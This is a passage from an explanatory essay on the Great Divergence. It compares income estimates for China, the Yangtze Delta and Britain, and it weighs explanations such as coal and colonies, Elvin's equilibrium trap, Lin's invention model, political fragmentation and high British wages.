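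| Year | China as % of Britain | Yangtze Delta as % of Britain | Yangtze Delta as % of the Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 80 | 140 | 82 |
| 1700 | 70 | 122 | 103 |
| 1750 | 44 | 77 | 70 |
| 1800 | 31 | 55 | 58 |

China as a whole was already poorer than Britain in 1600, but the Yangzi Delta was still richer than Britain in 1700 and fell behind by 1750. National averages show how much the typical person had, while figures for the richest regions help establish whether any part of China had conditions like those in England.

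The Delta figures are less certain than the national ones because, as VoxChina notes, the evidence for the Delta's position before the nineteenth century is indirect. Assuming a fixed lead of 75 percent over the rest of China also hides any change in that lead. More recent regional estimates put it at 64 to 67 percent for most of the Ming and Qing dates they cover, but at only 52 percent in the late Ming. Combined with the lower Ming incomes in the 2021 revision, the 52 percent lead would put the Delta less than 10 percent ahead of Britain in 1600. The new ratios barely change the estimated date when the Delta fell behind Britain.

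Europe has the same problem of scale. Between 1650 and 1800, unskilled workers in the port of Hamburg generally earned more than those in London and Amsterdam, while wages in inland German towns were less than half as high. Using Hamburg to represent Germany would greatly overstate German incomes.

Pomeranz has since accepted that parity until 1800 was an exaggeration and that a date between 1700 and 1750 is more realistic. The California School therefore dated the divergence between the leading regions too late, but it was right that comparing national averages makes the gap appear much earlier.

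### An income gap without lasting growth

In *Dating the Great Divergence*, the sociologist Jack Goldstone (2021) accepts that a gap may have opened after 1700 but denies that this was the Great Divergence. He reserves the term for the start of a new kind of growth, in which income per person keeps rising despite a growing population and passes all earlier peaks. After all, Italy was far richer than Britain in 1400 and gained no lasting advantage from it.

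He calls earlier bursts of growth "efflorescences", in which a group of innovations raises income for a few decades, then population growth absorbs any further gains. In Holland, the richest province of the Netherlands, income per person rose by 56 percent between the 1540s and 1590s thanks to better ships, drained land, peat, windmills and a growing share of European trade. But in the first years of the nineteenth century, income per person was only 4 percent higher than in the 1590s.

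Broadberry argues that Britain kept its earlier gains, and Goldstone replies that this was normal. Italian income was about the same in 1750 as in 1500, yet Italy did not industrialize first. Goldstone thinks incomes in preindustrial societies approached a ceiling of roughly $1,800 per person. According to VoxEU, new estimates put income in the leading region of Song China, about a thousand years ago, at just over $1,850 per person, slightly above Britain's average in 1750.

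Goldstone also doubts that British income grew as fast in the late eighteenth century as Broadberry and his coauthors estimate. Their accounts show farm output per person rising between 1750 and 1800, whereas other historians find that it fell by 25 to 35 percent. The accounts imply that Britain produced 84 pounds of meat per person in the first decade of the nineteenth century, more than the 81 pounds of beef and pork that the average person in China ate in 2018. Studies of calories and heights suggest that food became scarcer. If farm output per person fell by 25 percent, the estimate of growth in total income per person after 1750 drops from 0.39 to 0.20 percent a year, about the same as the long-run rate since 1270.

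This is a serious objection to the claim that modern growth was under way well before 1800. Goldstone's treatment of the seventeenth century is weaker. He calculates that English income per person would hardly have risen between 1650 and 1700 if population had kept growing by 0.6 percent a year. But that growth would have added about 35 percent to the population by 1700, and his calculation assumes that the extra people would have produced nothing.

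The disagreement between Goldstone and Broadberry is therefore partly over definitions. In the national figures, Chinese income per person fell by 31 percent between 1700 and 1750 while British income rose by 9 percent, so China's decline accounts for about four-fifths of the widening gap on a logarithmic scale. British growth accounts for about 70 percent of the further widening over the next century.

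Broadberry and Zhai (2026), in *Innovation and the great divergence*, agree that northwest Europe passed the Yangtze Delta only after 1700, but they trace the two regions' trends back to the fourteenth century and attribute them to different paths of innovation. They also report strong productivity growth in Britain after the Black Death, but Bouscasse and colleagues estimate from wages that English productivity did not grow before 1600. The early part of Broadberry and Zhai's account therefore remains uncertain.

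### A tripled population with little technical progress

China's large population supported a large economy. Population multiplied by income per person gives a total output about fifteen times Britain's in 1700 and about five times Britain's in 1840. But China's output rose by only 64 percent between those dates, while its population tripled.

In Kremer's model, if α, the exponent on population, is 2/3, tripling the population should roughly double output even without new technology. Chinese output rose less than that, which implies that technology got worse by about a fifth. If α is only 0.3, in line with the slope that Bouscasse and colleagues estimated for England, extra workers add less to output, and the model implies that technology improved by 18 percent over the 140 years, or about 0.12 percent a year. Both calculations overstate technical progress because they hold land fixed, although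 Chinese farmland expanded.

The population–ideas model does not predict rising incomes in a Malthusian economy, so falling income alone does not contradict it. But the larger population did not produce measurably faster technical progress, which is a problem for the model. Grain yields rose by 23 percent between 1685 and 1812, but more labor on each field could explain part of that increase. The accounts assume constant output per person in textiles, so progress there could have gone unrecorded. However, textiles and other manufacturing made up less than 5 percent of the economy in 1840, so even doubling their output would have raised total output by less than 5 percent.

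## Why China and India did not industrialize first

China and India together had about half the world's people in 1750, and China had led the world in many kinds of technology for more than a thousand years. According to some explanations of why neither industrialized first, a large population was an obstacle. According to others, it helped, but only with certain kinds of invention or under conditions that China and India lacked.

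### Coal and American land

In *The Great Divergence* (2000), Kenneth Pomeranz asks why England did not end up like the Yangtze Delta, a rich region of busy markets and household workshops that eventually ran short of land. Food, fuel, timber and the fibers for cloth all required land. Crowded regions in Europe and China could trade cloth for food and timber from elsewhere, but this trade grew too slowly to keep up with their populations.

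Britain escaped the limits of its own land because coal replaced wood as a fuel and American plantations worked by enslaved people supplied sugar and cotton. An acre of woodland yields roughly as much heat each year as a ton of coal, so replacing the coal that England and Wales burned in 1800 would have taken about 14 million acres of woodland. Pomeranz estimated that replacing Britain's American cotton with wool in 1830 would have taken another 23 million acres of pasture. The two areas together are about the size of England and Wales.

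China had plenty of coal, but most of it lay in the northwest, far from the Yangzi Delta's workshops and without a cheap water route to them. The Delta bought rice and timber from the Chinese interior. As the interior's population grew and its people made more of their own cloth, they had less rice and timber to sell and less need to buy the Delta's cloth.

*England's Divergence from China's Yangzi Delta* (Brenner and Isett 2002) traces the difference between the two regions to property relations. English tenant farmers had to compete for leases, which forced them to specialize and cut costs, while Delta peasants had secure access to land and could put their own food supply first. In a preface written two decades after *The Great Divergence*, Pomeranz cites estimates that farm output per worker in the Delta was still within 10 percent of the English level around 1820, and that output per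 acre was several times higher. These figures make it hard to blame backward farming for the Delta's failure to industrialize first, although they don't rule out an effect of property relations on other industries.

A more serious difficulty is that extra resources transform an economy only if people know how to use them. The historian Mark Elvin points out in *Defining the Explicanda in the 'West and the Rest' Debate* (2008) that China absorbed a huge amount of American silver without any basic change in its economy. Silver is money rather than fuel or fiber, so the comparison is imperfect, but coal presents the same problem. Britain had always had coal, but it became a substitute for millions of acres of woodland only after people learned to drain deep mines and smelt iron with coke.

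Pomeranz's theory also explains some periods better than others. American cotton became important to Britain only late in the eighteenth century, so it can't explain an income gap that had opened by 1750. Pomeranz attributes that gap mainly to falling Chinese incomes. In his view, coal and American imports kept British growth from stalling afterward, when population was rising quickly.

In this theory, a larger population may still produce more ideas, but to industrialize, a crowded region also needs energy and materials from outside its own fields and forests. In Kremer's model, better technology can always make up for a fixed amount of land, so there is no such requirement.

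### Elvin's high-level equilibrium trap

In the 1970s Elvin proposed that China's population was the obstacle to industrialization. He argued that by the late imperial period Chinese farming and water transport were so good that no simple improvement remained. He called this situation a high-level equilibrium trap. *Pattern of Chinese Past VIII* (2009) quotes the definition from his 1973 book, in which labor was getting cheaper and resources and capital more expensive, so peasants and merchants sensibly economized on materials and equipment rather than on labor.

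Suppose a valley's harvest in tons is c times the square root of the number of people, and each person needs one ton a year. When c is 10, the valley supports 100 people. Better manuring and crop rotation raise c to 12, and the population grows to 144. If traditional techniques can raise c no higher than 15, the population stops growing at 225 people, who eat the entire harvest and leave nothing to pay for new equipment. One more worker would add only half a ton, so a machine that replaced a worker would save very little.

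Elvin added that China's markets worked too well to encourage invention. If cloth ran short in one province, merchants could bring it from another more quickly and reliably than anyone could design a better loom. Cotton merchants had the money to improve the tools that peasant households used, but they knew little about how those tools were used because they bought finished cloth and rarely supervised its production. The peasants understood the tools but could not afford to improve them.

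Some of the best evidence for the trap comes from the early twentieth century, when modern machines were on sale in China. Elvin studied the kerosene-powered irrigation pumps that Chinese firms made in Shanghai. Farmers bought them where labor was unusually expensive, water had to be lifted in two stages, or farms were much larger than usual. Elsewhere the pumps didn't spread, even though manufacturers of modern machinery offered free training. This suggests that cheap labor and small farms could keep farmers from adopting a machine that already existed, but it does less to explain why nobody in China had invented one.

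*The High-level Equilibrium Trap* argues that the theory assumes what it is meant to explain. The valley gets stuck at 225 people only because c can't rise above 15, and a new crop or a better pump would raise that limit. The essay also questions the claim that China had no surplus. If landowners in the example hired workers only while each one added at least a ton, they would stop at 56 people, and half the harvest would be left over. The essay cites an estimate that about 30 percent of China's rural output was available as surplus, mostly in the hands of landlords, moneylenders and the state.

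Population did not simply expand to the limit either. In the lower Yangtze valley in the late eighteenth century, women married at about 17 on average. Yet Elvin and two colleagues estimate that those who stayed married had only slightly more than five children, which is too few unless couples were limiting births.

In *The Needham Puzzle* (1995), the economist Justin Yifu Lin tests the trap against the economic historian Kang Chao's estimates of farmland per person.

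| Year | Population (millions) | Farmland per person (mu) |
|---|---|---|
| 1109 | 121 | 5.5 |
| 1391 | 60 | 8.7 |
| 1592 | 200 | 4.0 |
| 1657 | 72 | 7.9 |
| 1776 | 268 | 3.3 |
| 1848 | 426 | 2.7 |

The trap doesn't explain why Chinese invention slowed after the thirteenth century. If crowding had stopped people from inventing labor-saving tools, they should have started again around 1400, when each person had over 50 percent more land than in 1109. But by Chao's count, the Chinese invented 35 major farm implements between 961 and 1279 and only four between 1369 and 1644, two of which used more labor. The trap could still help explain why invention failed to recover in the eighteenth century, when land per person was much lower.

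Wen (2011), in *Why Was China Trapped in an Agrarian Society*, argues that crowding encouraged invention. The Song dynasty (960–1279) lost a large amount of farmland to northern invaders while its population was at a peak, and it had larger cities, more trade and more inventions than the dynasties that followed. On this view, people with too little land moved into towns, where they learned from one another, and later dynasties drew them back to farming by acquiring territory. Wen's argument relies on a trade theory in which the price of food stays the same. But China grew nearly all its own food, so losing farmland would have made food more expensive and encouraged people to stay on farms.

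Elvin's trap comes closest to reversing the population–ideas model. In it, a larger population can have more ideas, but it also lowers wages and with them the reward for labor-saving ideas. Ideas that save land or materials would still be profitable. This fits Elvin's observation that Chinese technology kept improving in small ways under the Qing (1644–1911), and that these improvements mostly stabilized the existing system.

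### Trial and error, experiments and examinations

Joseph Needham, a British biochemist who became a historian of Chinese science, asked why China had been ahead of Europe for so long and why modern science nevertheless arose in Europe. China had invented gunpowder, the magnetic compass, paper and printing. In the late eleventh century it produced about 150,000 tons of iron a year, five to six times as much per person as Europe.

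Lin answers both of Needham's questions with one model of invention. Each attempt to do something differently is a random draw from the possible techniques, and it counts as an invention only if it is better than the best existing one. Before modern times, most draws came from farmers and artisans who tried something new while working. More workers meant more draws, so China, with about twice Europe's population until around 1300, had an advantage.

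The model also implies that this advantage fades. If the range of possible techniques never changes, the nth draw has a 1 in n chance of being the best so far. In a craft with a million draws a year, we would expect about 14 new best techniques in the first year, 0.7 in the second and 0.1 in the tenth. With 10 million draws a year, we would expect about 17 in the first year, but the same numbers in the second and tenth. A larger population reaches a high level sooner, but after that it doesn't find better techniques any faster.

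Something must therefore widen or improve the range. Lin attributes much of China's burst of invention between the eighth and twelfth centuries to migration from the dry north to the wet south. Rice could yield about three times as much as wheat or millet, and growing it well required new tools, seeds and crop rotations. Once farmers had found the best of these, progress slowed. This also answers one of Wen's objections to Lin, that China became less inventive after the Song even though its population eventually grew much larger.

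The scientific revolution of the seventeenth century let an experimenter in Europe make as many trials in a year as thousands of farmers could in their lifetimes, so the number of workers mattered less for invention. More importantly, science kept improving the range of techniques inventors could draw on. Lin argues that without science, experiments would have produced only a single burst of inventions like China's.

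Lin blames the civil service examinations for China's failure to make the same change. Government office was the most honored career in China, and from the Song dynasty onward the examinations were the way into it. Candidates had to memorize Confucian classics totaling 431,286 characters, which took about six years at 200 characters a day, and then study commentaries several times as long. Talented people had little reason to learn mathematics or experimental methods before they passed the examinations, and little time to do so once they held office.

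The Song dynasty had both the examinations and an unusually high rate of invention. This is consistent with Lin's theory, because in his account the inventors were mostly artisans who never sat the examinations. A bigger problem for the theory is that British artisans also made many of the early machines of the Industrial Revolution. Lin acknowledges that scholars still dispute how much science contributed to invention in the eighteenth century, and he is confident of its importance only from the mid-nineteenth century. His theory is therefore better at explaining why Britain and Europe kept growing than why Britain mechanized cotton spinning in the 1770s.

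China's problem went beyond a shortage of scientific talent. In the late sixteenth century Zhu Zaiyu, a Ming prince, used careful experiments and mathematics to work out equal temperament, the tuning system of the modern piano. Elvin concludes that China could produce such results in exceptional cases, but had no community that regularly produced, criticized and improved them. The examinations might explain why few people did this kind of work, but they don't fully explain why those who did failed to build on one another's results.

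Lin agrees with Kremer that larger populations produced more inventions in premodern times, when new techniques came from ordinary work. Lin argues that population size matters much less when new techniques come from experiments guided by science, where the number of trained researchers is more important.

### Clans and corporations

Avner Greif, Joel Mokyr and Guido Tabellini offer a reason why Europeans found it easier to build such communities. According to Stanford CDDRL's summary of their 2025 book *Two Paths to Prosperity*, people in both Europe and China in the early Middle Ages relied on groups outside the state for education, worship, settling disputes and help in hard times. In China these groups were increasingly clans. Kinship ties were weaker in Europe, so unrelated people formed corporations such as guilds, universities and self-governing towns.

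People join a clan by birth or marriage, whereas a corporation brings together people with a common purpose and needs rules that strangers will accept. A young man at a European university could study under scholars from other countries, much as guilds in the formal model discussed earlier let craftsmen learn from masters outside their families. The book extends the argument to law, politics and science.

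In an interview excerpted by Conversable Economist (2026), Mokyr says that Europe and China still differed little around 800 and diverged during the Middle Ages. Gaddo (2026), reviewing *Two Paths to Prosperity*, notes that many standard accounts date the divergence much later. The early date is the theory's main weakness. Pomeranz argues in general that if an old, deep difference had caused the divergence, its effects should have appeared sooner, yet the Yangtze Delta was probably still richer than Britain in 1700.

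One answer is that an institution's effects can change over time. The Asian Review of Books compares the book's argument to Edmund Burke's remark that arrangements that do harm at first may work out well later, and vice versa. Clans may have served China well while most knowledge was practical and local, then held it back once progress depended on large networks of strangers. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any date of divergence would fit it.

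Corporations such as universities and self-governing towns existed across most of Western Europe, and Italy had them centuries before it had factories, so they can't explain why Britain industrialized first within Europe. Nor did clans stop every useful idea from spreading in China. In the early eleventh century, a Song emperor bought large quantities of Champa rice, a fast-ripening variety from Southeast Asia, and had officials make it available to farmers in the Yangtze Delta. The new rice allowed them to grow two or even three crops a year.

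Whether a society was organized into clans or corporations would mainly affect how much it gained from a large population. If craftsmen learn only from relatives, a country of 200 million people contains thousands of small pools of knowledge, and adding more clans doesn't give anyone more people to learn from. Corporations connect these pools, so each extra person is more useful to the rest. On this view, a large population still helps, but the number of people who can learn from one another matters more than the number who live under one government.

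### Cotton, wages and skills in India

India led the world in exports of cotton cloth before British factories mechanized its production. In *Why Europe Grew Rich and Asia Did Not* (2011), Prasannan Parthasarathi argues that British manufacturers looked for spinning machines because they couldn't match the price or quality of Indian cottons in Britain or West Africa, and turned to coal because they were running short of wood. Indian manufacturers already made the best cloth and had enough wood, so they had much less reason to do either.

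Government policy reinforced the difference. Parliament banned imports of printed Indian cottons for domestic use in 1701 and the wearing of most printed cottons in 1721. This let British manufacturers develop a cotton industry with less competition. Lin similarly writes that Europeans working by hand could not compete with Asian cotton cloth, but whoever learned to make it with less labor would have an almost endless market.

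However, France also faced competition from Indian cotton. It banned printed cottons in 1686 but did not mechanize spinning first. This competition may therefore have led inventors to work on cotton without determining which country would succeed.

Stephen Broadberry and Bishnupriya Gupta put more weight on wages. In a 2009 article on Lancashire and India, they estimate that British wages were more than four times as high as Indian wages in the early eighteenth century, so British producers had much more to gain from labor-saving machines. As the machines improved, Britain had begun to overtake India in cotton textiles by the late eighteenth century, but because raw cotton prices were high, it did not fully overtake India until after the Napoleonic Wars.

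Parthasarathi had argued that weavers in South India lived about as well as British weavers because their wages bought a similar amount of grain. This can be true even if their silver wages were much lower. If grain costs a quarter as much in India, a weaver who earns a quarter as much silver can eat just as well. But an exporter who sells cloth for silver still pays a quarter as much for labor, and that cost determines whether a machine is worth buying. Broadberry and Gupta's measure, the silver wage, is therefore more relevant to explaining mechanization.

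Their explanation does not account for Britain's high wages. Broadberry and Gupta think that high silver wages in northwestern Europe reflected high productivity in making goods for trade. If so, part of Britain's advantage existed before the machines and must have had another cause.

India's large population may also have been less of an advantage than it appears. In a 2008 study of grain prices, Roman Studer found that most of the Indian grain trade remained local until well into the nineteenth century. Craft skills passed mainly within families and castes. An inventor in Bengal therefore could not easily sell to people elsewhere in India or learn from them.

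None of these explanations depends on a larger population having fewer ideas. Parthasarathi adds that producers need a pressing reason to look for a particular kind of idea, and Broadberry and Gupta add that labor must be expensive enough to make machines profitable. Local markets and closed crafts reduce the number of people who count as one population.

### Ideas from all of Eurasia

Supporters of the population–ideas model can reply that British inventors also drew on Asian ideas. Gunpowder, the compass and paper came from China, and European manufacturers learned from Indian cottons what customers wanted and how to print cloth. The large populations of China and India therefore contributed to the Industrial Revolution even though it began elsewhere.

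But Chinese and Indian producers could use their own countries' ideas at least as easily as the British could. For scale to favor Britain, ideas must have traveled to Europe more easily than to Asia. They may well have, because European ships carried most of the trade between the two continents and European printers published what travelers learned. If Britain could draw on the whole world and China only on itself, Britain's pool of ideas came from about four times as many people. The explanation then depends on both population and what gave Europeans better access to ideas, such as shipping, printing or openness to foreign techniques.

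Having an idea is also not enough to ensure that people use it widely. By the fourteenth century the Chinese had water-powered machines that could spin or twist many threads at once. Elvin reports that they had abandoned these machines by the first half of the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) and never revived them, although the population later grew to several times its earlier size. Between about 1860 and 1937, Shanghai's engineers mastered almost all of modern mechanical engineering by repairing, copying and then redesigning Western machines, but their machines spread surprisingly little into the surrounding countryside.

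## Political division in Europe and unity in China

Many historians attribute the different fates of Chinese and European inventions to politics. A single government ruled the land between the Mongolian steppe and the South China Sea for 1,008 years between AD 0 and 1800, according to *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018). Europe had 37 states in 600 and 114 by 1300. These historians argue that rivalry between European states protected new ideas that the ruler of a single empire could have suppressed.

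### Rivalry, exile and a shared market for ideas

Montesquieu and David Hume made early versions of this argument in the eighteenth century, and the economic historian Eric Jones developed it in *The European Miracle* (1981). Rulers who wanted better weapons or richer subjects competed for talented people, so they had reason to take in thinkers and craftsmen whom other governments had driven out.

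The number of rulers also matters. Suppose each ruler has a 50 percent chance of banning a new line of research. In a single empire, there is a 50 percent chance that the research stops everywhere. If ten rulers decide independently, the chance that all of them ban it is about one in a thousand. This protection disappears if a church or alliance can persuade all ten to act together.

The historian Walter Scheidel, in *Escape from Rome* (2019), argues that Europe stayed divided because no later empire replaced Rome's. Rome had ruled more than 80 percent of Europe's people, but no later power ruled more than about 20 percent. Scheidel examines seven occasions when a new empire might have formed, from the eastern Roman reconquests of the sixth century to Napoleon's wars, and concludes that small changes in events would not have produced a lasting one. He calls the absence of such an empire the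 "single most important precondition" for modern growth.

Part of Scheidel's reasoning concerns taxes. In *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, a review of his book, Koyama (2021) explains that Rome's tax system gradually disappeared in western Europe, so kings had to bargain with nobles for money and soldiers. This bargaining left room for parliaments and independent cities. Merchants also benefited from having several rulers to choose from. For example, a review from the Cato Institute notes that traders could choose among routes, which pushed down tolls.

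Scheidel's main example of a single decision-maker is the Ming court, which sent out a series of long sea voyages in the early fifteenth century. The voyages were enormously expensive and brought no material benefit, and they ended when opinion at court changed. European states kept sending ships partly because their rivals did. Ending the Ming voyages may have been sensible given their cost, but nobody else in China could have continued them.

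Division can also slow growth in the population–ideas model by cutting people off from one another's ideas. If one person in a million has a useful idea each year, an isolated country of 10 million gets 10 ideas a year, while each country in a connected continent of 100 million can use 100. Borders can also split markets, which delays the start of innovation in Chu and Peretto's models.

Joel Mokyr argues that Europe was politically divided but culturally united. As Koyama summarizes it, scholars across the continent belonged to a network known as the Republic of Letters, so a thinker who fled abroad could keep the same readers and critics. This created a single market for ideas that conservative rulers could not agree to close. The Qing state, by contrast, persecuted intellectuals throughout China in campaigns called literary inquisitions.

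Mokyr's version is compatible with the population–ideas model. Europe's 125 million people in 1750 could exchange ideas as one population, but no single censor could reach all of them. China had more people, but they lived under one government that could silence them all. The argument applies best to scholars, who wrote to one another across borders, and less clearly to craftsmen, who learned mostly by working beside a master.

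### Geography and the size of states

Because prosperity could have caused Europe's division, rather than the reverse, researchers have looked for causes of division that predate both. Jared Diamond proposed that mountains, forests and an indented coastline kept Europe divided. The economic historian Philip Hoffman objected that China is much more mountainous. About 33 percent of China proper lies above 1,000 meters, compared with 6 percent of Europe.

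Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023), in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, tested whether the location of mountains and farmland matters more than the total amount of rough land. They divided the world into 65,641 hexagons, each with a radius of 28 kilometers, about a day's walk. Every hexagon begins as an independent state in 1000 BC. Over 500 rounds of five years each, neighbors fight over border hexagons, with more fighting where the land is productive. The chance that state i wins a war against state j is

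Yᵢ/(Yᵢ + Yⱼ) × 1/(1 + d)

where Y is the total productivity of a state's land and d measures how far terrain and climate hinder conquest. If d is zero, a state with three times its rival's resources wins 75 percent of the time. In very rugged country d is 2, so the stronger state wins 25 percent of the time, the weaker one wins about 8 percent, and otherwise the border stays where it was. Border hexagons can also break away, especially from large states.

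The researchers ran the simulation 30 times and measured unity by squaring each state's share of a region and adding the squares. The score is 1 if one state holds the whole region and 0.2 if five states hold equal shares. China's average score passed 0.5 around AD 500 and approached 1 by 1500, when Europe's was still about 0.2. They then removed the two geographical differences in turn.

| Barriers to conquest | Differences in farmland | Result |
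|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | China unifies and Europe stays divided |
| No | Yes | China unifies first, and Europe follows a few centuries later |
| Yes | No | Almost the same as with both |
| No | No | China and Europe unify at a similar pace |

Either difference is therefore enough to make China unify first. The North China Plain is a large, flat and fertile area from which one state can overpower the rest, while Europe's best land is scattered. China's mountains are mostly in the south and west and don't cut through this plain, which answers Hoffman's objection.

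The authors took several of the model's settings from research on past battles rather than choosing them to match the map of Eurasia, so the match isn't just a result of tuning. But the model does worse elsewhere. It predicts large, lasting states throughout sub-Saharan Africa, although the only one the authors recognize there before 1500 is Ethiopia. It also puts the main American empires in Argentina and the eastern United States rather than in Mexico and the Andes. The authors were able to correct these results by adding disease in Africa and the slow spread of maize in the Americas, but only after they had seen the errors.

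The model also fails to produce the Roman Empire. Even with a stronger Roman army and a better Mediterranean climate, the simulated empires seldom reach beyond the Alps. When the simulations start from the political map of AD 250, a Roman Empire that collapses never returns, whereas China reunites after every collapse. This supports Scheidel's view that Rome was the exception. The simulations can show that geography made division likely in Europe, but they can't support his view that division made Europe rich, because they don't include invention.

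Ko and colleagues add a military reason for China's unity. Nomadic cavalry repeatedly attacked from the steppe, the grassland to China's north, and small Chinese states lacked the resources to defend themselves. Even Guangzhou, in China's far south, is almost as close to the steppe as Vienna is, on western Europe's eastern edge. Europe faced weaker attacks from several directions, which separate states could handle better than a single distant capital.

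They estimate that one more nomadic attack per decade raised the long-run probability of Chinese unity by 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points. At the average of 2.5 attacks per decade, that amounts to about 16 to 21 points. They argue that the weather, rather than Chinese politics, set the timing of attacks, because nomads attacked largely when drought or cold killed their herds. This matters because a unified and wealthy China might have attracted more attacks, which would produce the same pattern. The estimate comes from China alone, and their account of why empires failed in Europe relies on historical narrative.

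### War as a tournament

Hoffman emphasizes the military effects of Europe's division. He treats war among its rulers as a tournament in which they spent heavily to win, learned from each war how to fight the next one better, and eliminated states that couldn't keep up.

The standard mathematics of contests helps explain why evenly matched rivals buy more military force and gain more experience from using it. Suppose two rulers compete for a prize worth £4 million, and each one's chance of winning equals his share of the total force. If both pay £1 for a unit of force, each does best by buying 1 million units. If one of them has to pay £3 a unit, he buys only 250,000, and his rival cuts back to 750,000. Their combined force falls by half, and so does the experience they gain. An empire with no equal has even less reason to improve its weapons. In the simulations, Europe typically had several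 middle-sized states of similar strength, while one state dominated China.

The historian Tonio Andrade disputes how different China was from Europe, pointing out that it was often divided and at war before 1683, when a long peace began under the Qing. He accepts that rivalry drives military innovation, so he mainly differs in dating the divergence in weapons later. Hoffman's tournament explains military technology better than cotton spinning or iron smelting, since a ruler could win wars without making his subjects more productive.

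War also destroyed much of what rivalry between states might have encouraged people to build. Ko and colleagues find that wars between states were more common in Europe and that European taxes were higher, while China's population grew faster in peacetime. But China's wars were deadlier, because whole empires collapsed. The records Ko and colleagues use list five Chinese wars before 1750 with more than 5 million deaths each, compared with two in Europe, although all such figures are highly speculative.

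A few disasters can outweigh long periods of faster growth. A population of 100 million that grows by 0.4 percent a year for 200 years reaches 222 million, but losing 40 percent of its people in a civil war leaves it with 133 million. A population that grows by only 0.2 percent a year without such a disaster reaches 149 million. Ko and colleagues consider China's greater instability a major barrier to lasting growth before 1800.

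The historians Jean-Laurent Rosenthal and R. Bin Wong suggest that Europe's frequent wars encouraged manufacturers to work in towns, where they used more equipment and less labor than in the countryside. If Rosenthal and Wong are right, European rulers helped prepare for industrialization by accident, through destructive wars, rather than by competing to govern well.

### Counts of Chinese inventions

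China was also divided at times, so its own history is a more direct test of whether invention followed population or political division. The economist Yasheng Huang built a database of 10,350 Chinese inventions from the fifth century BC to the nineteenth century AD. Jesus College, Cambridge, reports in a summary of one of his talks that he drew them from Joseph Needham's *Science and Civilisation in China* and a history by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He found that inventiveness declined after the period between the Han and Sui dynasties (about 220 to 580), when China was mostly divided.

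In the ChinaTalk interview *Autocracy and Stagnation*, Huang calls those centuries China's "European moment" and the peak of its technological inventiveness. Like Europe after the fall of Rome, he says, China had frequent wars and changes of government, greater freedom of thought, and talented people who moved around.

Population does not explain this peak. China had about eight times as many people in 1840 as in AD 1 or 800. For the larger population to produce fewer inventions a year, the average person would have to be less than about an eighth as inventive. If only the number of inventions per person had fallen, the total could still have risen, which would be easier to reconcile with Kremer's more general equation.

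The counts are less reliable as a measure of how important the inventions were. Huang gives every entry the same weight, so a slightly better hoe counts as much as printing. Gunpowder and printing both came after 580, so giving them more weight might move the peak later. Historians also have to date inventions from surviving texts and objects, which may place them centuries too late. And because Needham was especially interested in what China had done before Europe, his volumes may cover later improvements less fully.

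Even a perfect count of inventions would not separate the effect of political division from the effects of everything else that changed between 220 and 580. Huang's description of the period includes war, freedom of thought and mobility, any of which could matter without the others. The period is also a single case of division, however many inventions it contains.

The Song dynasty (960–1279) is the hardest case for the argument. Broadberry and Zhai estimate that Chinese productivity grew between the 980s and the 1120s, when the Northern Song governed most of China. Ironworkers smelted with coke, farmers adopted seed drills and better harrows, and shipyards built larger and more seaworthy ships than Europe's best. Productivity mostly fell under the Ming and Qing. All three dynasties ruled a largely unified China, so unity alone can't explain why only the Song was inventive.

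Supporters can reply that the Song faced powerful rival states to the north and lost northern China to one of them in 1127. This is a fair point about the dynasty's second half, and the rivalry may have mattered earlier too. But a theory that counts China as divided whenever it was inventive could never be proved wrong. A more consistent reply, close to Jack Goldstone's idea of efflorescences, is that an empire could produce a burst of growth but was unlikely to sustain it.

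Chinese productivity also grew during the period of division between the 1620s and 1690s, when the Ming collapsed and the Qing fought to replace them. Broadberry and Zhai, however, attribute this growth to new territory and to population losses, which encouraged people to use more equipment per worker. Periods of division in China were usually also periods of war and depopulation, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of political competition.

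### India and other divided regions

In the fractured-land simulations, a large state regularly forms in northern India, but the Deccan plateau and the heat of the south keep it from conquering the whole subcontinent. This roughly matches Indian history, in which several southern states resisted the Mughals. Scheidel also places South Asia between Europe and China in how easily empires could form. If political division were enough to explain Europe's advantage, India should have shared some of it.

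Mokyr's condition of a shared culture doesn't clearly distinguish Europe from India. Indian scholars could communicate across political borders in Sanskrit and Persian, much as Europeans did in Latin. India's closed crafts may have been the real obstacle, but in that case how knowledge moved between people matters more than the number of states.

Southeast Asia was even more divided than Europe. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues reply that its states were usually too small and fragile, and that Europe benefited from having medium-sized ones. Koyama makes a similar point about the city-states of ancient Greece and medieval Italy, which prospered but eventually could not afford to defend themselves against larger neighbors. These distinctions are reasonable, but each one narrows the theory. If the theory requires lasting division, medium-sized states and a shared scholarly network, Europe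 may be the only example, which would leave no other region to test it on.

Koyama finds the argument fairly persuasive but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how much division mattered, and that researchers have studied India and the Middle East much less than Europe and China. Scheidel argues that trade, colonies, science and parliaments all depended on the absence of empire, so evidence for any of these causes also counts as evidence for his explanation. This makes his version especially hard to measure.

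Political division also has difficulty explaining the timing. Western Europe had been divided for about a thousand years before English productivity began to grow around 1600, and for much of that time it was poorer than the leading parts of Asia. Broadberry and Zhai's index of famous scientists grew faster in Britain than in China only from the seventeenth century. Division may have been necessary for the change, but something else must have determined its timing. Printing is one candidate, because it made it much cheaper for scholars across Europe to circulate their work. Europe's growing population is another, since a larger network of scholars would have produced more ideas.

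Political division also does not explain which part of Europe industrialized first. The Holy Roman Empire, which covered much of central Europe, may have contained as many as 1,000 sovereign states, but the first cotton-spinning factories opened in Britain, a single kingdom with one Parliament.

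## High wages, cheap coal and the choice of machines

In Robert Allen's explanation, the Industrial Revolution began in Britain because expensive labor and cheap coal gave inventors there a reason to develop machines that would have lost money in France or India. In *Spinning their Wheels*, Allen (2018) attributes Britain's unusual prices to a trade boom that its imperial policies had created.

The argument concerns wages relative to the annual cost of using a machine, which is the machine's price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which it wears out. At 5 percent for each, a £100 machine costs £10 a year. It saves money if it replaces more than half a worker where wages are £20 a year, or more than one and a quarter workers where wages are £8. Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, estimates that the ratio of wages to this cost was about the same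 in England and France at the end of the Middle Ages. The ratios diverged after 1600, and by the eighteenth century the English ratio was up to two and a half times the French one.

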